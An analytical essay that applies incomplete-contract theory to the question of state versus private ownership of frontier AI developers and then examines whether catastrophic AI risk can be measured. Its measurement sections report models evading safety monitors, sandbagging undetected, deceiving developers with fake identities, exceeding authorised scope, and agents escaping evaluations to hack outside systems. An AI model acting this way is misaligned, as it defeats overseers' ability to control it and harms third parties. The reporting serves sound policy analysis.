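# Does Ownership Matter When AI Risk Cannot Be Measured? Public and Private Control of Frontier AI Developers

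## What does the economics of ownership say about public and private firms?

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, belong to private investors, and in 2026 writers and politicians argued over whether the state should own them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, technology policy commentators Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning both companies into public laboratories if investors lose faith in them. They think market incentives have already pulled both away from the public interest that their founders promised to serve. Adam Thierer opposes both full state ownership and partial stakes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would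 then choose which firms and technical solutions deserve support, and he expects competition to choose better.

Some people hope that changing who owns frontier AI developers would lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Economists have a theory of when it matters who owns a firm. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) used it to build the standard model of public against private provision for services such as prisons, schools and refuse collection. Public ownership here means ownership by the state, so a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange counts as private. The theory starts from the counterintuitive result that ownership makes no difference under certain conditions.

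### Complete contracts

A contract is complete when it specifies what each party must do and will receive in every possible situation. Suppose a government wants every new AI model to be tested for three months and wants no model released if it fails. It can put those terms into an employment contract with the head of a state-owned developer, or into a licence or supply contract with a private one. If these contracts are complete, they already settle every decision an owner would normally make. Both managers have the same instructions and face the same penalties, so they do the same thing.

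Less obviously, the result also holds when the manager can hide things from the government. Economists call the problem moral hazard when the government cannot see how hard the manager works, and asymmetric information when the manager knows something the government does not. In either case the government has to base pay on what it can measure, such as a bonus for each passed test and a fine for each incident, and it will get less safety than if it could see everything. But it can offer an employee the same bonus and fine as a contractor, so it falls short by the same amount either way. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, concludes that ownership does not matter if hidden effort and hidden information are the only imperfections. A government could then reach any goal, economic or otherwise, through a detailed contract without owning anything.

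The difficulty of seeing what an AI developer does is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer public or private ownership. Any argument for or against public ownership has to rest on something that contracts leave out.

### Residual control rights

Real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not provide for every future situation. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalls that he and the economist Sanford Grossman recognized this in the summer of 1983. Lawyers had long known that actual contracts are ambiguous and omit important things, but the formal literature had dealt only with complete contracts. Grossman and Hart argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide how to use it wherever contract and law leave the matter open. They called this right residual control and defined ownership by it.

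Hart gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but nobody thought to mention it in the contract. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig and more expensive for the plant to burn. The mine's owner can therefore supply high-ash coal and demand a high price for switching, because the plant has no other mine nearby. Economists call this a hold-up. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, he could order low-ash coal and replace the mine's manager if she refused.

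Buying the mine also weakens its manager's reasons to improve it. A manager who owns the mine can carry out her own ideas for running it better and keep the gains. As an employee, she needs permission, and her boss can take part of the gains in exchange for giving it, so she will put less effort into having ideas. Giving control rights to one party therefore strengthens that party's reasons to invest and weakens the other's. The purchase also does little for the plant if nobody else can run the mine, because the manager can hold up her employer as easily as she once held up her customer. The same caution applies to a state that buys an AI developer, since it acquires the computers and trained models but not the researchers.

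A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was about residual control of AI. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work but excluded two uses: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. Both sides agreed that AI should be useful to the state, but they disagreed about who decides which uses are forbidden. A few months later, the government temporarily restricted access to an Anthropic model that the company had judged ready for release, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The article concludes that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership.

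In Hart's terms, the two are closer than that conclusion suggests, because ownership matters only for the authority it carries. But shares and control can be separated. A rule that gives officials a say over releases moves some residual control to the state without transferring any shares, while a state shareholding may bring in dividends but no power over decisions. Thierer mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies, as well as reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or splitting profits. Under Hart's theory, the votes attached to such a stake would matter, but the income would not. Economists are already applying the idea to smaller questions in AI. *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses it to examine who should control an AI agent that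 acts through a person's account on a platform, when the person holds the account but the platform decides how an agent may operate it.

### What the parties can see and what they can prove

How much a contract can cover depends on who can see a fact and who can prove it. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* separates actions that the other party cannot observe from actions and circumstances that nobody can prove to a third party such as a court. This distinction can be divided further into four levels, and testing an AI model before release can illustrate all of them.

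The number of hours that a developer spent on tests is verifiable, because a judge can read the logs, and a contract can set a minimum. Whether the testers worked carefully may be observable but unverifiable, because an official who sits with the team can tell that they are rushing but has no document that would convince a court. A bad result that the manager saw and left out of the report is private information. There may also be shared ignorance, where neither the manager, the official, nor any outside expert knows whether the tests could have caught a dangerous model.

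Contracts can deal directly with whatever is verifiable. When one party has private information, contracts have to work through incentives, and ownership does not matter as long as the contract is otherwise complete. Ownership does matter when something is observable but unverifiable. The parties cannot write it into an enforceable contract, but once both see what has happened they can bargain over it, and the owner bargains from a stronger position. The 1997 model deals only with this case. When neither party knows the relevant facts, they have nothing definite to write into a contract or bargain over.

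### The 1997 model

The older theory of the firm needs some changes before it can be applied to governments. In the coal example, the buyer gains because it invests more after the purchase. Applied to a prison, this would mean that a bureaucrat becomes more inventive once the state owns the building, which Hart finds hard to believe. The 1997 model therefore assumes that only the manager invests, and he can do so in two ways.

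In the model, G, an official who acts for society, signs a contract for a basic service with M, the manager who runs a facility such as a prison. The contract sets a price P₀, which is M's fee if he owns the facility and his wage if the state does. A private developer that sells to the public and has no contract with the state can also fit this model, because Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract with the firm, and vice versa.

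After signing, M chooses how much effort e to put into cutting costs and how much effort i to put into raising quality. The service is then worth B to society and costs M an amount C to provide:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved by cutting costs, b(e) is the quality lost as a result, and β(i) is the gain from quality improvements, net of their cost. If M hires fewer or cheaper guards, the payroll falls by c and the prison becomes more violent, a loss of b. Each unit of effort costs M one unit of money. The contract is vague enough that neither kind of change violates it.

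Once both sides can see M's ideas, they renegotiate and split any gain from agreement equally. What each would get without an agreement depends on who owns the facility, because changing how it operates requires the owner's consent.

The ideal benchmark, which economists call the first best, is the choice that makes total surplus −b(e) + c(e) + β(i) − e − i as large as possible. Writing c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ in the same way, the conditions are

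c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

Effort should increase until the benefit of the last unit equals its cost. For effort spent on cutting costs, the benefit is the saving minus the damage the cut causes.

Under private ownership M needs nobody's permission to cut costs. He keeps the whole saving, and G bears the whole loss of quality. An improvement is different, because M sees no money for it unless G agrees to pay more, and in that bargain M gets half the value. So he maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, and chooses effort such that

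c′ = 1 and ½β′ = 1.

He leaves the damage b out of his calculation, so he cuts costs too much. He also improves quality too little, because he bears the full cost of the effort but receives only half of the benefit.

Under public ownership M needs G's consent for both kinds of change. G can also dismiss him and go on using some of his ideas with a new manager. The model puts this into a number λ between 0 and 1, the share of the value of M's ideas that cannot be had without M himself. A λ of 1 means that nobody can replace him. At a λ of 0 anyone could carry out his ideas, so G has no reason to pay him for them. M can bargain only over the share λ and gets half of that, which leads to

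(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1.

M now takes the damage into account, because G sees it and will pay only for the saving net of the damage. But M keeps only a small part of the gain from any idea he has, so he cuts costs less than he should. He also puts less effort into quality than the private manager does, unless λ is 1, when their efforts are equal.

Public ownership thus prevents excessive cost cutting, but the public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Whether public or private ownership is better depends on the sizes of these effects, and the model gives a ranking only for extreme cases. Under Proposition 3, private ownership is better in two situations. In the first, cost cuts do very little harm to quality. In the second, there is very little room for cost cuts of any kind and state employees are replaceable, so only effort on quality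 matters and the private manager supplies more of it. Under Proposition 4, public ownership is better when the damage from a cost cut almost wipes out the saving, provided that either the public manager is nearly irreplaceable or quality improvements hardly matter. Under Proposition 5, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. Quality would always be lower in private firms if the model left out effort on improving it (i).

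### A worked example

Simple functions show how large these effects can be. Let c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = ½, and let the damage be b(e) = θe, where θ measures how harmful cost cutting is.

The private manager ignores the damage, so his conditions give e = 4 and i = 1 for every θ. He saves 8, adds 4 to quality through improvements, spends 5 on effort and does damage of 4θ, so the surplus is 7 − 4θ. The public manager chooses √e = 2/(4 + θ) and i = ¼. The table omits the constants B₀ and C₀.

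| θ | Arrangement | e | i | Cost saving | Change in quality | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First best | 1.78 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 7.11 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | Private | 4.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | Public | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 3.23 |
| 1 | First best | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | Private | 4.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Public | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.84 | 3.03 |

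At θ = 0.5, private ownership does much better overall, and even its quality is slightly higher because its improvements outweigh the harm from its cost cuts. At θ = 1, the harm fully offsets the improvements, and public ownership does very slightly better. The ranking changes at a θ of about 0.99.

Public ownership becomes better only at such a high θ because a public manager with a λ of ½ does very little. If the manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1), public ownership is better from a θ of about 0.41. If λ = 0, the public manager does nothing, the surplus is zero, and private ownership is better at both values of θ in the table. How the state treats its own employees can therefore matter as much to the comparison as how dangerous the cost cuts are.

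### Where the assumptions stand

The article states its main assumptions on pages 1132 to 1135, and anyone who wants to apply its results to AI needs to know them.

The paper first assumes that the official represents society's interests perfectly (p. 1132). It later relaxes this assumption, with corruption as a reason to distrust privatisation and patronage as a reason to distrust public provision. A footnote adds that the official gives no weight to the manager's own welfare. If he gave it full weight, the first best would be achievable.

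The assumption on page 1134 is that both the official (G) and the manager (M) can observe e, i, b and c, though neither can prove them to an outsider. They therefore bargain with the same information and always agree on the best use of whatever ideas M has produced. The only inefficiency is in how much effort M made beforehand. The assumption also explains why a public manager worries about damage at all, since G would not value a saving any less for harm that G could not see.

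On the same page, "The Proper Scope of Government" assumes that c′ − b′ is never negative, so an extra cost cut never destroys more than it saves. The paper calls this an important substantive assumption, admits that skimping on the training of guards could well violate it, and adds that the excluded case is easy to analyse. In the worked example, the private manager stops where c′ = 1, so the assumption holds at his chosen effort only if θ is at most 1. The ranking in the table flips when θ is just below that limit.

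Both parties in the model are also risk neutral, and neither has a wealth constraint (p. 1135). Risk neutrality means that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion dollars counts the same as a sure loss of a million, and without wealth constraints either party can always pay what a bargain requires. Finally, the parties depend on each other because there is only one facility and one customer.

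### Prisons, weapons and AI developers

Hart and colleagues apply the model to prisons and find that contracts can cover more than critics suppose. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, publishes 463 standards, 38 of them mandatory, and a contract can adopt any of them. But most concern process. They require a prison to have a written policy and usually do not specify what it must contain. The rules on the use of force and the quality of staff, which matter most for violence, are limited.

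"The Proper Scope of Government" acknowledges that evidence on what private operators do with that freedom is sparse. In Tennessee, a state evaluation compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries, against 21 and 51 at the public ones, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The evaluators played this down because reporting practices may have differed, and they rated all three prisons highly. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won a contract to detain immigrants by underbidding a rival, partly on wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR could hire guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses without breaching it. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR also broke its contract on training, and the immigration service did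 little about it, so part of that failure was weak enforcement, which the basic model leaves out. On balance, the paper concludes that the damage from cost cutting in prisons is similar in size to the savings, and that there is little room for improving quality. These are the conditions covered by Proposition 4, and the paper favors public prisons, most firmly for maximum security.

They reach the opposite conclusion on weapons procurement. Cost cutting could do serious damage there too, but the buyer can largely prevent it by contract, because a weapon has to meet "well-specified performance requirements". Innovation in weapons design is very important, and private suppliers probably have stronger reasons to innovate. Proposition 3 therefore points to private ownership.

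The worked example can reproduce both conclusions. With no scope for quality improvement, as in a prison, public ownership yields the larger surplus when θ is about 0.65 or higher. At θ = 1, the surplus is 1.28 under public ownership and zero under private ownership. If that scope is restored and its value doubled, as for weapons, so that β(i) = 8√i, private ownership yields the larger surplus at every θ that the assumptions allow. At θ = 1, the surplus is then 12.00 under private ownership and 8.28 under public ownership.

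A frontier AI developer has features of both. The facility is its computing clusters and trained models. A cost cut is a saving of money or time that may lower safety without breaking any contract or rule, such as a shorter round of tests, a smaller security team, or a release before the monitoring is ready. Effort on quality goes into more capable models and better safeguards. The value of innovation is similar to that in the weapons case, and if β is very large the model favours private ownership. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) describes a similar trade-off without algebra. It argues that nationalising frontier developers might make AI safer but would very likely make it slower to arrive and less capable. Khanna is responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who argue that AI may deserve state control similar to that of nuclear technology, which is also dual-use.

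Safety's place in the contract, however, looks more like the prison case. A rule that obliges a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it resembles the prison standards that require a manual, and it leaves a manager in a hurry about as much freedom. Competition does not solve this problem. Hart and colleagues warn against equating private ownership with competition, since state firms can compete and private firms can be monopolies. They also find that competition for customers restrains harmful cost cuts only where customers can judge quality for themselves, an assumption they consider plausible for schools and probably wrong for health care. Buyers of an AI model can tell whether it writes good code but are badly placed to judge whether it adds to a catastrophic risk, and most of the harm would fall on people who did not buy the model.

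Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, which suggests a high λ and makes the model more favorable to public ownership. But a high λ helps only if the state pays its employees for their ideas. Schneier and Sanders want their proposed public laboratories to match civil service pay, and they accept that researchers who dislike this can go elsewhere. In the model, a fixed salary would work much like a low λ, since the manager would gain nothing from a better idea. The model also doesn't allow the manager to leave once the work has begun, whereas researchers can resign.

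The model gives no general verdict on AI developers, because the scope for innovation is great and safety is poorly specified. Hart and colleagues leave hospitals undecided for much the same reason, since both the gains from innovation and the damage from cutting corners are enormous there. A reader who thinks that a contract can specify safety will favour private ownership, as for weapons. A reader who doubts it will lean towards state ownership, as for prisons, but only if the state's own developer is not too sluggish or if innovation matters less than it seems to.

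Both conclusions depend on the assumptions on pages 1132 to 1135. The argument for state ownership assumes an official who wants what society wants and who can see, from inside the developer, how a cost cut affects safety. Both arguments assume that a cost cut does less damage than it saves, which is a demanding assumption when the damage could be a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do ten trillion dollars of harm and dropping a set of tests saves ten million, the assumption holds only if dropping the tests raises the chance of catastrophe by less than one in a million. The parties must also be able to pay whatever their bargain requires. The argument for private ownership by analogy with weapons depends on the performance requirement. A navy can refuse a torpedo that misses its target at the agreed range, but a government could refuse an AI model on the same grounds only if someone can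 measure how dangerous the model is.

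## Can anyone measure how likely a frontier AI system is to cause a catastrophe?

An owner who asks how dangerous an AI model is may be asking what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. By the end of 2026, evaluators could measure capability fairly well and behaviour roughly, but nobody could measure the chance of catastrophe. An owner needs that figure to judge whether the expected harm from a cost cut exceeds the savings.

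### Capability

Hacking tests give the clearest measurements of what a model can do. Evaluators build simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model can break in without human help. Britain's state-run AI Security Institute describes its hardest range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its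 Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Other testers can check such a result by running the model again or by using a different test. The security firm Irregular used a different test, with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Both tests found a large jump between the same two models.

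Thesis9 sets out the limits of the range result. The testers switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So a member of the public using the ordinary version might not be able to break into a real company.

For safety, underestimating a model's abilities is the more serious mistake. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. OpenAI ran into this problem with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. One way for a model to reach the framework's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. While GPT-6 Astra was still in testing, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview*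 (2026) stated that the model had reached it. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra could escape detection when testers told it to underperform on purpose, so a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Once a model beats the hardest range every time, testers also can no longer use that range to measure how much stronger the next model is. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has the same difficulty with the skills that matter for AI research. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those skills as "getting harder to measure".

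### Behaviour

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety in tests (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of how it reported its own actions.

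Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI evidently trusted its measurements enough to act on them despite the timing and the risk of losing customers. Jackson nevertheless objects that a private company made the decision alone. No outside body had set the standard or could have enforced it.

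OpenAI had tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra raised roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned, meaning that it acted more as its developers intended.

The AI Security Institute got a less comforting result from the same model. In its simulations of attacks on shared software projects, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson describes how it invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better in one kind of work and worse in another. But an owner who saw only one would be badly misled about whether the new model was an improvement.

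Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Developers try to address this by monitoring models in real use, partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that monitoring became harder with GPT-6 Astra, which is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers asked Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

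### The chance of a catastrophe

Developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and considers catastrophic harm from unnoticed misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Misalignment here roughly means that something in the model's workings would strike a well-informed person as unethical, illegal or contrary to the model's intended character.

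The report divides the risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm it would then do, and the share of that harm which safeguards would fail to prevent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only "if you could measure these things". If each of the three factors lies between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. In the earlier example, dropping a set of tests made sense only if it added less than one in a million to the chance of catastrophe. Neither the word "low" nor an estimate with a thousandfold range is precise enough to show whether that condition is met.

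Anthropic allows for some of this uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz, its individual claims add up to a "very low" risk, which the company raises to "low" in case its reasoning is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow. The company has no past catastrophes it could use to check how much either possibility should add to its estimate.

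Expert forecasts differ widely too. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate changed few minds. These forecasts predate every model discussed here, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, still describes opinion as divided on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

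### How little a clean record proves

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale considered here, but simple statistics show that this is only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose that every frontier developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that one year's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n developer-years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

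(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the yearly risk is below 0.1%, n must be about 3,000. With ten frontier developers, that would take 300 years without a catastrophe. Three years without a catastrophe at any of the ten would give 30 developer-years and an upper bound of about 9.5% per developer per year.

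Thirty developer-years without a catastrophe put an upper bound on the risk, but they do little to distinguish between the possibilities below it, including zero. Suppose someone initially thinks the yearly risk per developer is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The chance of thirty developer-years without a catastrophe is 74% if the risk is 1% and 99.7% if it is 0.01%. After seeing that record, this person should still give the 1% figure a probability of 43%. If ten developers each posed a 1% risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world would be nearly 10% each year.

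The calculation also assumes that the years are comparable, and in AI they are not. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by the start of December the AI Security Institute had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a generation of models lasts four months before a more capable one replaces it, ten developers build up only about 3.3 developer-years of experience with each generation. The upper bound is then 59% a year, which is too high to be reassuring. Pooling the generations would lower the bound, but it requires the disputed assumption that a more capable model is no more dangerous than the last one.

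The same arithmetic shows why capability is much easier to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate under those conditions were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Twelve runs are enough to show a high success rate because success is common and the institute could repeat the test on the same model. Catastrophes are rare, and researchers can't repeatedly cause them to measure how often they happen.

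### What near-misses add

One objection is that safety engineers don't wait for disasters, because smaller failures happen more often and reveal the same weaknesses. AI developers had several such failures in 2026, some of them serious. In one, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together during the incident.

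Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's August report that the company's models had open access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation that should not have allowed it. On three of those occasions, a model hacked a real website, a rate of about one in 47,000. The record of catastrophes is not enough to calculate such a rate. But the danger is already visible, because agents are leaving their test environments and attacking other people's computers.

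These incidents also led to improvements. Anthropic discovered its own only when the trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6 Astra included stricter isolation and an alignment test the model had to pass before employees could use it. OpenAI also began to monitor all of the model's internal work, including its written reasoning.

Still, estimating the rate of catastrophes from near-misses means multiplying the rate of near-misses by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. None has so far, so the rule of three applies again. On the statistics alone, three hacks without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance of up to 63% that the next one ends in catastrophe. A figure that high is not credible, but ruling it out takes a judgment about how much damage these particular models could do, and that judgment will be out of date when more capable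 ones arrive. A thousand contained incidents would lower the bound to 0.3%, but having that many incidents would itself suggest that the developer was unsafe.

Near-misses are therefore better evidence of whether risk is rising or falling than of how high it is. If a developer's agents escape more often this year than last, with the same monitoring and the same amount of use, its safeguards are probably getting worse relative to its models. An owner can act on that without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. But the count includes only incidents that someone noticed, and better monitoring will raise it even if nothing else changes. Mowshowitz emphasizes that Anthropic's ordinary checks had missed the three hacks.

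The developer's staff also usually learn of an incident before anyone who might want to restrain them. After OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently waited weeks before telling officials, according to Jackson.

### What insiders know

Some of the facts that outsiders lack are in a developer's files, and others are not known to anyone. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best evidence for telling the two apart.

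METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A developer whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice and correct a dangerous change. Chan and Huamani observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that before this investigation, the public had learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies themselves. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews.

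METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The range is wide for an investigation with so much access, even though the pace of research is far easier to measure than catastrophic risk.

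Readers cannot check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. All of it exists in a usable form, and could be read by a state that owned Anthropic or by a regulator with a legal right to see it.

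Access did not remove the uncertainty, however. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly unsure what to make of it. A new owner would get the company's data but would face the same uncertainty on those questions.

METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with what the company had written privately. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR suggested that "roughly two" would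 have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

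In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR and Anthropic could agree on "very low" partly because neither had to give a number.

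Owners also decide how closely outsiders can examine a developer. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety halfway through the autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review in October, relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it held the right to decide, which is a residual control right in Hart's terms.

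Even an owner with access to every file would have to tell good safety research from bad. Suppose an official wants an AI model to do this, and tests it by asking which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs. If the model agrees with a panel of experts on 60 pairs, when guessing would give 50, the margin of error is about ten pairs either way, so the model may hardly be doing better than chance. The experts may also disagree or be wrong. A research proposal has no clear result to check a verdict against, unlike a test on a cyber range, where a model either breaks in or doesn't. The official would need some other way to judge safety research before trusting the AI's judgment of it.

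### Fitting the evidence to the four levels

A dangerous capability can be verified once a model has displayed it. For example, a contract or law could require extra security for any model that completes a named cyber range, and a court could check the records of the runs. It is harder to prove that a model lacks a capability. A well-drafted rule would therefore require the developer to act when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did, without waiting for proof of danger.

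How verifiable an AI model's behaviour is depends on how it is measured and who observes it. A score on an agreed test is verifiable, so a contract could forbid the release of a model that scores worse than its predecessor. Behaviour in daily work is observable but unverifiable to people who use the model and read its logs. They may be sure that it has become less trustworthy and still be unable to prove it to a judge. Their knowledge is private information to anyone outside the company. In the 1997 model, the official in charge is assumed to see what the manager sees. For AI behaviour, this holds only if someone on the official's side works closely enough with the system to observe it.

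Neither insiders nor outsiders know how likely a catastrophe is. Insiders know more about what affects the risk, including the incidents, the speed of research and the weak points in their monitoring. They can also often tell whether the risk is rising or falling. If a developer dismisses half its monitoring staff, for example, everyone who works there can see that the risk has gone up. But they cannot say whether it has gone up by one in ten million or one in a thousand. OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic has delayed training its next one, without knowing the size of the risk. A contract that capped the yearly risk at one in a million would be little use, because nobody could prove a breach before a catastrophe happened. Even a catastrophe would not strictly prove one, since an event with a chance of one in a million can still happen.

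## What happens to the ownership comparison when the owner cannot see safety?

The 1997 model assumes that an official can see the damage from a cost cut and subtracts it from the public manager's pay. For frontier AI, the official may be unable to do this, because nobody knows how much a given cut raises the chance of a catastrophe.

Hart and colleagues do not work out this case, so the derivations below are this reference's own. They use the same functions as the earlier worked example, with c(e) = 4√e for savings, θe for damage, and β(i) = 4√i for quality improvements, and they keep λ at ½. The answer depends on exactly what the official cannot see.

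### Everyone shares the same estimate

The model still works when nobody knows the damage, if the official and the manager agree on an estimate of it and can both see how deep a cut is. Suppose they agree that cutting costs is harmless with a probability of 999 in 1,000 and otherwise does damage of 500 per unit of effort, so the expected damage is 0.5 per unit. Both parties are risk neutral, so the official subtracts 0.5 from the saving just as if the damage were certain. Expected damage replaces b(e) in every equation and nothing else changes. Private ownership yields a surplus of 5.00 and public ownership 3.23, the same as when both parties knew that θ was 0.5.

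Only the official's estimate of the danger affects the bargain, because the manager does not pay for the damage. If the manager thinks cuts are ten times as dangerous as the official does, he gains nothing by saying so.

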